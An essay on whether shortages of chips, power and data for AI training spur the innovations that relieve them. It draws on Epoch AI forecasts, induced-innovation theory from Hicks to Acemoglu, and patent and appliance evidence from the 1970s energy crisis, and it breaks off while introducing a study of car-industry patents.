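# Whether AI Scaling Bottlenecks Induce the Innovations That Remove Them

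## What would it mean for a bottleneck to cause its own removal?

Over the past decade, AI developers have improved their systems largely by scaling, which means training each generation with more computing power and more data than the last. Researchers call the computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The compute used to train leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard.

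Growth at that pace strains the supply of chips, electricity and training data, and any of them may run short. A bottleneck is an input whose slow growth holds back progress even when everything else is plentiful. Forecasters disagree about what would happen once one appeared. Some rely on induced innovation, an old idea in economics that when an input becomes scarce and expensive, the people who need it put more effort into doing without it. On that view, a chip shortage would lead to methods that need fewer chips, which would more or less end the shortage. Others expect the shortage to delay progress by years. The two sides often differ about what counts as removing a bottleneck, so the terms need defining first.

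### Compute and effective compute

Models also improve because developers find better ways to use the compute they have. This is usually called algorithmic progress and measured by the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The name is a little misleading, because a good part of the gain probably comes from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. A separate statistical estimate, in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, is about sixfold. The exact rate is uncertain, but nearly every estimate is high.

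Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 1e25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better model with 3e25 FLOP and newer algorithms. With its 2025 algorithms, the company would have needed 1e26 FLOP to get a model that good. The new model's effective compute is therefore 1e26 FLOP, which is the compute it used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Effective compute grew tenfold, with a factor of 3 from more compute and about 3.3 from better algorithms.

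### What might run short

In 2024 Epoch AI published a study of how large training runs could get by 2030. It examined three limits on supply (electric power, AI chip manufacturing capacity, and training data) and one limit on time, which it called the latency wall. A model learns in a long series of steps. In each step a signal passes forward through the model's layers and then back to adjust them, and the next step can't start until this is done. Larger models need more of these operations in sequence, and signals take time to travel between chips. Developers can use more text per step, but past a certain amount the model learns less and less from the extra text. Epoch estimated that the latency wall would cap training runs between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

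That ceiling is far off. Taking all four limits together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about ten thousand times the roughly 2e25 FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and roughly the same increase as from the far less capable GPT-2 of 2019 to GPT-4. Power looked likely to be the first limit reached, followed by chip manufacturing.

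Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, again judged the trend feasible through 2030, but Epoch has since grown warier about the pace. Its newsletter essay from the same year, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the wait between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. In November 2026 Epoch AI still expected the main trends to last through 2030, although the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs.

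### Four responses to a shortage

If one of these limits binds, the companies it hurts can respond in four ways, which differ greatly in speed and in how much invention they involve.

Companies can build more supply, which takes money and time but no discovery. Epoch AI estimated that a developer could have new gas or solar capacity three to five years after deciding to pay for it, and that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years.

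Companies can substitute another input for the scarce one. A company that cannot get enough power in one place can split a training run across data centres on several electricity grids, which uses up network capacity instead. It can also train on fewer chips for longer.

A third possibility is that developers adopt a method that already exists. Multi-query attention, for example, cuts the memory a language model needs to keep track of the text it has already processed. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tried it mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so it looked unremarkable. As models grew and memory became scarce, developers used it in Google's PaLM and several other large models, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* recounts. This kind of response can be very quick because the research is already done. But the stock of existing methods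 is limited, so a quick fix of this kind is poor evidence about how long the next new idea would take.

Last, they can invent something new. For example, one way past the latency wall would be to make it useful to put far more text into each training step, but nobody yet knows how to do that. The theory of induced innovation is mostly about invention under pressure, which is also the hardest response to put a date on.

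Real episodes mix these together. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from an AI news site, attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text) to companies running out of chips and researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The chip shortage may have led to the more efficient methods, but the same researchers would also have wanted them with twice as many chips.

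### Counting the trend only once

Algorithms and chips were already improving before any shortage. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. Such improvement is background progress, which would have happened anyway and is already part of the trend. Only improvement beyond it can count as compensation for a shortage.

If the chip supplier of Davidson's company failed, the company would have the same 1e25 FLOP in 2026 as in 2025. Algorithmic progress at the usual factor of 3.3 would raise its effective compute to 3.3e25, compared with 1e26 if chip supplies had been normal. That increase might look like a recovery, but because the algorithms improved no faster than usual, they would not have made up for any of the factor of three lost to the shortage.

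Forecasts tend to assume continued improvement, so it is easy to count the same improvement twice. A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times the size of the one behind Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, but Epoch AI expected it to draw only about 200 times the power. The difference comes from more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs, which Epoch had already assumed. Someone who responds to the resulting power shortage by saying that chips will get more efficient is counting a gain that the forecast already includes. Repeating this error for every input would make any bottleneck seem minor.

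Cases where things go well can also mislead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 1e26 FLOP to train, only about five times GPT-4's figure, and that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. This doesn't prove that ingenuity can replace compute, because Anthropic was not short of compute in any ordinary sense. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of that money could go to the experiments that produce better algorithms. The episode shows that small training runs can yield strong models, but not what would have happened if compute for experiments had also been scarce.

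### Three claims

Once background progress is set aside, there are three positions left to argue about.

The strong claim is that a shortage barely delays progress, because extra invention replaces nearly everything the missing input would have contributed. The weak claim is that a shortage redirects effort, which recovers part of the loss. The opposing claim is that a shortage slows the research that would have ended it, so progress slows by more than the missing input alone would explain.

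One number, the share of the loss that extra invention recovers, separates them. It equals log(*a′*/*a*) divided by log(*c*/*c′*), where *c* and *c′* are the yearly growth factors of compute in normal times and during the shortage, and *a* and *a′* are the yearly gains from algorithms in the same two conditions. The formula uses logarithms because the gains multiply. For the company whose compute froze, *c* is 3, *c′* is 1 and *a* is 3.3. The 5× in the table is an arbitrary middling value.

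| Outcome in the year of frozen compute | Gain from algorithms | Effective compute | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms stay on trend | 3.3× | 3.3e25 | 0% |
| Strong claim | 10× | 1e26 | 100% |
| Weak claim | 5× | 5e25 | 37% |
| Denial | 2.5× | 2.5e25 | −26% |

For the strong claim to hold, algorithms would have to deliver three times their usual gain in the same year, starting as soon as the supply of new chips stopped. Perhaps for that reason, people express it more often as an attitude than as a forecast. One commenter on *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, wrote that a shortage of electricity or hardware "would simply tilt the equation" toward methods that need less compute. The comment describes induced innovation but doesn't estimate how long it would take.

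Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress with no additional hardware. If they could, a chip shortage would matter much less. But the cause would be a large increase in research labour, which might arrive with or without a shortage.

Something close to the weak claim has been around for years. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, forecast that compute growth would soon slow and that further progress would need a partial shift toward more efficient hardware and algorithms. It thought the slowdown might already have begun. Training compute kept growing fivefold a year, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that a bottleneck is near.

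*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents the clearest version of the view that a bottleneck does not cause its own removal. It measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. In its model, algorithms improve through experiments, which require compute, so the long-run growth rate of algorithmic progress is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the long-run growth rates of both algorithmic progress and the time horizon.

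This result is about the model, and it depends on the assumption that compute is the only research input that matters. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and point out that it rules out the software-driven acceleration that Forethought discusses. They also checked their theory against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found that time horizon rises with training compute in the regular way they expected. But that check covers the effect of training compute when the algorithms stay the same. It does not test whether research slows when experiments get scarce, which the denial depends on.

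Some evidence on that part points the other way. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Half would have been possible even under a cap of eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that large developers buy by the tens of thousands, though the other half needed more. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This weakens the denial but does little to support the strong claim. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace while compute stalls, none of the loss is recovered, as in the first row of the table.

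Davidson's example gives a second reason for the denial, unrelated to experiments. Some algorithms work better the more compute a model gets, so part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a by-product of scaling. In the example, the 2026 algorithms trained with only 1e25 FLOP match what the old ones would have done with 2.5e25. The gain shrinks from 3.3 to 2.5, which gives the last row of the table. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much.

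Between the extremes are models in which research needs both people and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, halving compute with the same research labour slows progress by about 27 percent, and restoring the old pace would take about 76 percent more labour. The number of human researchers cannot grow that fast. AI systems might supply the extra labour, but they run on the same scarce chips.

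## Why would scarcity steer invention, and when would it not?

Economists have argued about why scarcity would steer invention since 1932, when the British economist John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially invention that saves the input that has become more expensive. Hicks used the idea to explain why so many inventions saved labour. In Europe, capital had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, making labour relatively expensive.

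The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that scarce labour led American manufacturers to adopt machinery faster than their British rivals did. Robert Allen, also a historian, has argued that high wages explain why 18th-century Britain took up the spinning jenny quickly, while France and India, where wages were lower, lagged. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2010) recounts both arguments in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* but points out that although high wages make a labour-saving machine more attractive, they also leave fewer workers to use new technology and less profit to pay for it.

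### Relative prices and shares of cost

The economist W. E. G. Salter attacked Hicks's argument in 1960, in a passage quoted in the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). Salter wrote that a business wants to cut its total costs and has no special reason to cut any one part of them. If a factory spends $60 on wages and $40 on machinery for each unit it makes, an invention that takes $5 off the machinery bill is worth exactly as much as one that takes $5 off the wage bill. Higher wages give the factory more reason to welcome savings of any kind. On this view, Hicks failed to distinguish inventing new methods from using less labour with known methods, which high wages do encourage.

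Charles Kennedy replied in 1964 that inventors have to choose between kinds of improvement. Acemoglu (2001) works through the argument in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*. A firm can make both its labour and its capital more productive, but improving one faster means improving the other more slowly. Kennedy drew the best available combinations of the two growth rates as a curve, now usually called the innovation possibilities frontier. If labour takes a share *s* of costs, the firm picks the point that maximises *s* × (growth of labour productivity) + (1 − *s*) × (growth of capital productivity).

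In the factory above, making labour 1 percent more productive saves about 60 cents, and doing the same for machinery saves about 40 cents. If the two improvements are equally hard, the factory works on labour. It keeps shifting effort towards labour until one more point of machinery improvement would mean giving up only two-thirds of a point of labour improvement, which is the ratio of 40 to 60. Salter was right that a dollar saved on labour is worth the same as a dollar saved on machinery, but a given percentage improvement saves more dollars on a bigger bill. This changes Hicks's claim, because an input attracts invention through its share of total cost, which does not always rise when its price does.

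One of two weak points in Kennedy's theory was its assumption that firms maximise the immediate rate of cost reduction. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, agrees with the earlier critics Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus that this is hard to justify. Profit maximisation would be more natural, but the model fails under it. A firm that doubled its labour, its capital and the productivity of both would quadruple its output, so a firm that took prices as given would want to grow without limit.

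The theory's other weak point was that it simply assumed the frontier, as Nordhaus objected in 1973. Kennedy's model doesn't explain who does the research, what it costs, or how past inventions change the ones available next. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about a bottleneck, because the model assumes that inventors can always get faster progress on the scarce input by accepting slower progress on something else. Whether they can is a large part of the disagreement.

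### Directed technical change

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, rebuilt the theory by separating the people who invent from the people who produce. The model has two inputs, labour *L* and some other input *Z*, which could be energy, skilled workers or computing power. Output is

Y = [γ(AL)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)(BZ)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A and B are the productivity that technology gives to each input and γ is a fixed weight. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs with σ below one are complements, like lorries and drivers: a haulage company with half its lorries gains little from extra drivers. Above one they are substitutes, like two fuels that the same power station can burn.

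Each machine works with only one of the inputs, and its inventor has a monopoly on it and rents it to producers. Scarcity of *Z* affects what an inventor earns from a machine for *Z* in two ways. It makes goods that depend on *Z* more expensive, so producers will pay more for each machine that helps make them. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. But it also leaves less *Z* for the machines to work with, so the inventor rents out fewer of them. This is the market-size effect, which Hicks and the writers of the 1960s missed.

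The price effect multiplies the relative reward for improving *Z* by (Z/L)^(−1/σ), and the market-size effect multiplies it by Z/L. Together they make the relative reward proportional to (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ). The table shows the effect when the supply of *Z* halves and nothing else changes.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Reward for improving Z, relative to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16× | 0.5× | 8× |
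| 0.5 | 4× | 0.5× | 2× |
| 1 | 2× | 0.5× | 1× |
| 2 | 1.41× | 0.5× | 0.71× |

With σ at 0.5, scarcity doubles the reward for inventions that make *Z* go further. With σ at 2, the reward falls to about 0.71 of its old level, because producers can switch to labour so easily that inventors do better by making labour more productive. When σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, as in Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which multiplies fixed powers of research labour and compute. Under that formula, a shortage of compute does not increase the incentive to look for compute-saving research methods.

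The formula implies that, for given technology, the relative reward for improving *Z* is proportional to total spending on *Z* relative to spending on labour. A shortage of *Z* therefore turns invention toward *Z* if it raises that relative spending, and away from *Z* if buyers respond by spending relatively less on it. This makes Acemoglu's model close to Kennedy's rule about cost shares, but with a profit motive for inventors to follow it.

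In the same equations, each new invention for *Z* makes the next one less valuable. With σ at 0.5, the doubled reward returns to its old level once B has risen 1.41-fold relative to A. If the two kinds of invention cost the same throughout, inventors then stop favouring *Z*. Half the old supply, used 1.41 times as productively, does the work of 71 percent of the old supply. That is a recovery of one half in logarithms, the measure used in the formula for the share of a loss that invention recovers. In general the recovered share is 1 − σ, so recovery is complete only if nothing else can replace *Z* at all. The relative price of *Z* first quadruples, then falls to about 2.8 times its original level as invention eases the shortage.

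The recovery can be stronger if inventions build on earlier inventions of the same kind. The version of the model in Acemoglu's 2014 paper has a parameter for this, δ, which runs from zero (both kinds of past work help equally) to one (only past work of the same kind helps). Solving that version gives a recovered share of (1 − σ)/(1 − δσ) for complementary inputs. The share is two-thirds when both parameters are 0.5, and it approaches full recovery as δ approaches one. This is probably the theory's best support for the strong claim that shortages barely delay progress. But the formula gives only the eventual balance of technology, not whether the recovery takes two years or fifteen.

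### More invention, or only different invention

All of these results concern B relative to A. The ratio can rise because inventors improve *Z* faster, or because they neglect labour, or both. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, make this tradeoff explicit by assuming that the total amount of research is fixed. In the long run of their model, the ratio of cost shares determines how much faster the scarce input can improve for a given slowdown elsewhere. If the scarce input takes a tenth of costs, slowing the improvement of everything else by 0.1 percentage points a year lets the scarce input improve 0.9 points faster. The first change lowers output growth by 0.09 points and the second raises it by the same amount, so at the margin the redirection adds nothing to growth. It still matters a great deal over time, because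 without it the scarce input would take a growing share of income. The faster progress on the scarce input is visible in patents and efficiency figures, but the slower progress elsewhere is easy to overlook.

Acemoglu's 2010 paper reaches a related result for competitive firms that choose their own technology. These firms already use the methods that give the most output, net of costs, in their circumstances, so a method they adopt only after an input becomes scarce would have made them worse off before. American factories may well have used more machinery because labour was scarce, as Habakkuk thought, but in this setting the machinery was not an advance, because British factories would have lost output by copying it. A shortage can bring a real gain only if there was too little invention to begin with, for example because knowledge leaks to competitors or inventors collect only part of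 the benefit they create.

The 2010 paper models how scarcity affects the total amount of invention in a world of that kind. A monopolist chooses one overall level of technology by weighing what users will pay against the cost of development. Scarcer labour raises that level if better technology lowers the value of an additional worker. If better technology raises that value, scarcity lowers the level because fewer workers can benefit from the technology. Scarcity discourages invention in most standard models of economic growth, including any with σ equal to one and fixed exponents.

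The argument applies to any input, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the input being labour. When technology lets each unit of the scarce input do more, and doubling every input doubles output, the exact condition is that scarcity raises total invention only if the ratio of spending on the scarce input to spending on the other input is below (1 − σ)/σ. The scarce input must therefore take less than half of total costs when σ is 0.5, and less than a fifth when σ is 0.8. When σ is one or more, scarcity cannot raise total invention at any cost share.

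However, scarcity itself raises a complementary input's share of costs. If σ is 0.5 and the input starts with a quarter of costs, halving its supply raises its share to 40 percent before any new technology arrives, and halving it again raises the share to 57 percent, which is over the limit. New inventions would reduce the rise but could not prevent it indefinitely. In this version of the model, a mild shortage therefore encourages invention overall, but a severe enough one discourages it. In the 2002 model, inventors would still favour the scarce input in the severe case, because that model describes only the balance between two kinds of invention. Inventors could therefore concentrate on a bottleneck while inventing less than before.

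Scarcity more reliably raises total invention when the new technology takes over the scarce input's tasks altogether, as when a machine replaces a worker. In Acemoglu's example, which uses made-up numbers, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and employment falls by almost half. The index of how far machines have taken over rises from 0.75 to 0.80, a fairly small response.

This distinction probably matters more for AI than the total. A compute shortage would make developers less interested in algorithms that work better with more compute, like those in Davidson's example, and more interested in methods that use something else in its place, such as better training data. A chip shortage could therefore lead to a lot of visible ingenuity and still leave developers with worse algorithms for when chips are plentiful again.

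### Bottlenecks that attract attention without a price

Rosenberg thought that prices and profits, which the models above rely on, explained too little about what engineers work on and when. Businesses always want lower costs, so this cannot explain why a particular problem gets attention in a particular decade. Rosenberg looked instead at problems that production makes obvious, which the paper's subtitle calls "focusing devices".

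Many of the cases start when one part of a system improves and the other parts can't keep up. Around 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor and colleagues demonstrated cutting tools made of a new steel alloy that could take heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could neither run that fast nor bear the strain. Within about a decade manufacturers had redesigned the frames, drives and controls, and some of the new parts, such as lever-operated gear changes, went well beyond what the steel required. Rosenberg concluded that the size of a discovery need not be systematically related to the size of the problem that prompted it.

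Some of these solutions already existed. When bicycle makers in the 1890s found a quick way to shape the outside of a wheel hub, drilling the inside became the slow step. They sped it up with an oil-cooled drill that gunmakers had been using on barrels.

Strikes had a similar effect. Cotton manufacturers facing a strike by skilled spinners in 1825 asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help, and he developed the self-acting mule, a largely automatic spinning machine. William Fairbairn designed a riveting machine after boilermakers walked out. By his account, two men and a boy could use it to fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. In both cases the employers feared losing the labour completely, which gave them a stronger motive to invent than wages alone would suggest.

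The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar pattern in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply. He called a component that holds back a growing system a "reverse salient", a military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Engineers concentrate on such a component and turn it into a set of defined problems, which they can't always solve within the existing system. For example, the early direct-current networks could not send power far at a reasonable cost, and the lasting solution was a rival system, alternating current.

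Attention of this kind matters for limits that have no market, such as the latency wall on training runs. Nobody buys or sells latency, so no price rises as the wall gets closer, but the engineers running the training would soon notice it.

These histories are weak evidence that bottlenecks get solved, though, because they come mostly from problems that somebody solved. Rosenberg wrote that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. One of the footnotes describes a failure. In the 16th century, armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making thicker plate, until a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Armourers were focused on the problem and had strong incentives to solve it, but metal thick enough to stop a bullet was too heavy to wear.

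Rosenberg also asked why farming had produced fewer such inventions than industry, and suggested that farmers usually lacked the training to solve the problems they met. AI developers are much better placed, since the people who hit the limits often have the skills to get around them.

### When the theory predicts a useful response

Taken together, these arguments set four conditions for a shortage to produce much invention that eases it.

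Scarcity steers invention toward the scarce input only if that input complements the others, so that a shortage raises what buyers spend on it. Researchers still dispute whether compute and research labour are complements, and the answer may differ between training a model and running experiments.

For scarcity to steer invention, inventors also have to expect it to last. In Acemoglu's model, an invention is worth its yearly profit divided by the interest rate, which assumes that the profit goes on forever. Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and an invention takes two years to develop. If everyone expects the shortage to end in three years, the extra profit from scarcity lasts only one year and is worth about a tenth as much as under a permanent shortage. If they expect it to last ten years, the extra profit is worth about 55 percent as much. An announcement of new factories can therefore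 weaken the incentive to invent years before the factories make anything.

Buyers rarely know in advance how long a shortage will last. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, apply Acemoglu's model to China's 2010 limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The limits ended in 2015, but companies outside China had to plan without knowing when that would happen.

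Scarcity can induce an invention only if the research itself is promising. A higher reward draws more people to a problem, but if the problem is like the armourers', it mostly adds expensive failures. The theory helps little here, because its models assume how difficult each kind of invention is. Nordhaus's objection therefore still partly applies to directed technical change.

Finally, there has to be spare research capacity. If every qualified researcher already has a job, work on the bottleneck takes researchers away from other work, as it does under the fixed research budget of Hassler and colleagues. When Alfaro and colleagues fitted their model to the rare-earth episode, inventions of one kind seemed to make further inventions of the same kind harder. They think this may reflect a limited supply of some input to innovation.

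AI complicates this last condition. In the 2014 version of Acemoglu's model, research needs only scientists, and a shortage of *Z* leaves their number unchanged. AI researchers also need compute, so a chip shortage can make compute-saving methods both more valuable and harder to find.

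## Did high energy prices produce energy-saving inventions?

Economists have tested these ideas on energy more than on any other input. The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 and later shocks made energy much more expensive, and prices peaked in 1981 before falling. Patent offices kept detailed records throughout, so researchers can follow invention through a full rise and fall in prices, which nobody can yet do for AI chips.

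### How strongly patenting followed prices

The best-known estimate comes from *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002), which compares energy prices with U.S. patents granted between 1970 and 1994. An earlier draft (Popp 1999) sorted the patents into 22 groups, half concerning energy supply, such as solar power or making liquid fuel from coal, and half concerning demand, such as heat pumps or ways to reuse waste heat from factories. Popp dated each patent by its application, which is close to when the research happened, and left out patents by foreign inventors and government agencies.

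The outcome was each group's share of all successful patent applications by American inventors. A simple count would have been misleading because the total fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to under 32,000 in 1985, then rose to 59,000 by 1990, for reasons that had little to do with energy.

Inventors also need something to build on, so Popp measured how useful earlier work in each field was. A patent lists the earlier patents it draws on. For solar patents granted in 1975 and solar patents filed in 1980, for example, Popp divided the number of citations by the number of possible pairs between the two groups. After allowing for the ageing of knowledge and for changes in how often patents cite others, the result showed how fertile each year's patents had been for later inventors. The regression was, in simplified form,

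log(field's share of patents) = constant + η × log(energy price) + θ × log(fertility of earlier work) + other factors

where η is the price elasticity of patenting, the percentage change in patents that follows a 1 percent change in price. In the published version, which covers 11 technologies, the long-run elasticity is 0.354, as Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports. If the price of energy doubles and stays there, the field's share of patents eventually rises by a factor of 2^0.354, or 1.28. A technology with 1 percent of all patents would end up with 1.28 percent.

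The rise is gradual because Popp assumed that inventors judge future prices from past ones, giving each year 0.829 times the weight of the year after it. A doubling of prices would therefore raise the share by only about 4 percent in the first year. Half of the full response arrives within 3.7 years, and the average delay is 4.9 years. (The 2003 paper gives both figures but swaps their labels.)

Ley, Stucki and Woerter later found almost exactly the same elasticity as Popp in data on industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. Energy prices that were 10 percent higher over the previous five years were associated with 3.4 percent more green patents.

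A cleaner test comes from around 2009, when new drilling methods made natural gas much cheaper in North America while limited export capacity kept it expensive elsewhere. Cheap gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power less competitive, so it should discourage invention in those fields. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) finds that a 10 percent change in the gas price moved the number of clean patents per active inventor by about 5 percent in the same direction. The elasticity was 0.51 when estimated using only the price change caused by shale gas, which had nothing to do with clean technology. It fell to 0.30 after accounting for how inventors' output changes over a career.

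The shale episode also bears on whether inventors need to expect a price change to last. When Dugoua and Gerarden weighted patents by later citations, the shale elasticity rose to between 0.70 and 0.96. They suggest that people expected cheap gas to persist, which would matter most for risky research with a large payoff.

All of these estimates are below one, so doubling the price brings between roughly a quarter more patents and at most twice as many, with most estimates nearer the low end. Patents don't measure efficiency, so these figures can't go directly into the formula for the share of a loss that invention recovers. Still, they seem to fit the weak claim, that a shortage redirects effort, better than the strong one.

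### Why the rush ended before prices fell

Americans filed 10 successful applications for solar patents in 1972, 104 in 1974 and 367 in 1977. By 1981, when energy prices peaked, the number had fallen to 208, and in 1990 it was 26. Patents on general heat exchangers rose from 340 in 1972 to 505 in 1977, then fell to 382 in 1981. Most of the technology groups peaked in the late 1970s, but there were a few exceptions, such as patents on burning waste for energy, which rose in the late 1980s as landfill space ran short.

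If price had been the only influence, inventors would have kept up their pace until at least 1981. Popp attributes the difference to diminishing returns, because inventors had already found the easier improvements and each new patent gave the next inventor less to work with. The citation measure fell over time in most fields. It changed by 26 percent in an average year, which changed patenting by 6.8 percent, by the draft's estimates. Changes in energy prices changed patenting by 3.4 percent, and by only 5.2 percent even in the crisis years 1974 to 1980.

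So the state of the research mattered about twice as much as the price, though the two are hard to separate. A price rise attracts more inventors, who use up the good ideas faster, so some of the decline in the fertility of research is an effect of the price. Expectations may also have mattered. Popp notes that energy cost nearly the same in 1979 and 1984, but that people in 1979 expected it to become more expensive. Inventors filed 295 solar patents in 1979 and 104 in 1984. Loss of government support is a less likely cause, because patenting began to fall under President Carter, when federal support for energy research was at its highest.

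The estimates, including the headline elasticity, also depend heavily on the fertility measure, which is a constructed variable. When Popp replaced it with a simple time trend, the price effect for the demand technologies became negative, which would mean that expensive energy discouraged energy-saving inventions. Popp takes this as proof that the model must include fertility, which is reasonable because a trend cannot capture fields like fuel cells, where fertility rose until about 1980.

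The earliest part of the response probably involved little new research. In the draft's estimates, doubling energy prices would more than double patenting on supply technologies in the same year, but leave it only about 14 percent above normal a year later. Patenting on demand technologies would be 74 percent above normal at first and about 110 percent above normal the year after. Popp attributes the difference to the demand technologies being mature, so that improving them meant starting new projects. Many supply technologies, he says, had never reached the market because energy was too cheap, and inventors could take those ideas "off the shelf" when prices rose.

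These were shelved techniques, like multi-query attention in AI before memory became scarce. The evidence for them is indirect, because Popp inferred them from the timing of patents. Prices are also similar from one year to the next, which often makes their effects hard to separate in a regression. But the raw patent counts are consistent with shelved techniques. Solar filings rose from 10 to 36 in 1973, and the embargo only began that October, so inventors either already had something to file or had started work before the shock.

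Solar patents grew more than twentyfold between 1972 and 1975, but a forecast that extended that trend would have been badly wrong by 1980.

### New designs, or different choices among known ones

Patents show inventive activity, but not which products went on sale. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) uses data from the Sears mail-order catalogue, which listed the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters between 1958 and 1993. From these data, the paper estimates the cost of building a model with a given capacity and energy use in each year.

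This let them split progress into three parts. The first is the overall rate of innovation, or how quickly manufacturers made products cheaper both to buy and to run. The second is the direction of innovation, or how much cheaper energy savings became relative to other improvements. The third is the shift in sales toward efficient models that manufacturers already knew how to build.

Energy prices had no statistically significant effect on the rate of innovation for any of the three products, but they did affect its direction for air conditioners. A 10 percent rise in electricity prices cut the extra cost of an efficient room air conditioner by about a tenth, and the effect for central units was similar. Newell and colleagues found no such effect for water heaters. One likely reason is that water heaters were harder to make efficient. In 1975, using 10 percent less energy added about 4 percent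 to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12 percent to that of a central one and 40 percent to that of a water heater.

They then simulated what average efficiency would have been if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. Relative to manufacturing costs, actual electricity prices rose 24 percent over the next two decades and gas prices rose 69 percent.

| | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
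|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in energy efficiency after 1973 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Share due to energy prices | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Share due to government standards | 24% | not tested | 68% |
| Share due to neither | 43% | 62% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100 percent because the effects interact. The figures run to 1993, except those for central air conditioners, which end in 1988. The price share for room air conditioners is too imprecise to rule out zero.

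Higher prices therefore caused between a quarter and a half of the improvement, but that share overstates how much invention they produced. For both kinds of air conditioner, the shift in direction had almost no measurable effect on average efficiency. Most of the price effect came from manufacturers changing which feasible models they offered, so it was adoption more than discovery. Much of the remaining improvement was background progress.

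Buyers also had to notice energy use before high prices led to more efficient products. Makers of room air conditioners hardly responded to electricity prices until the government made them display energy-efficiency labels around 1981. After that they responded about as much as theory predicts, over roughly five years. Makers of central air conditioners responded without labels, perhaps because buyers look more closely at a more expensive purchase, so labels were probably not the whole explanation.

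Cars show a different pattern, because car makers could switch away from the expensive input. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, tracked car companies' patents across 80 countries. Fuel prices differed between companies because they sold in different countries, which tax fuel differently. This addresses a weakness of Popp's data, since Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2012) point out in the working-paper version that figures for a single country may reflect economic shocks that affected both invention and energy prices. They counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to exclude those of little value. The resulting data included about 6,500 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and about 18,500 "dirty" ones, for combustion engines.

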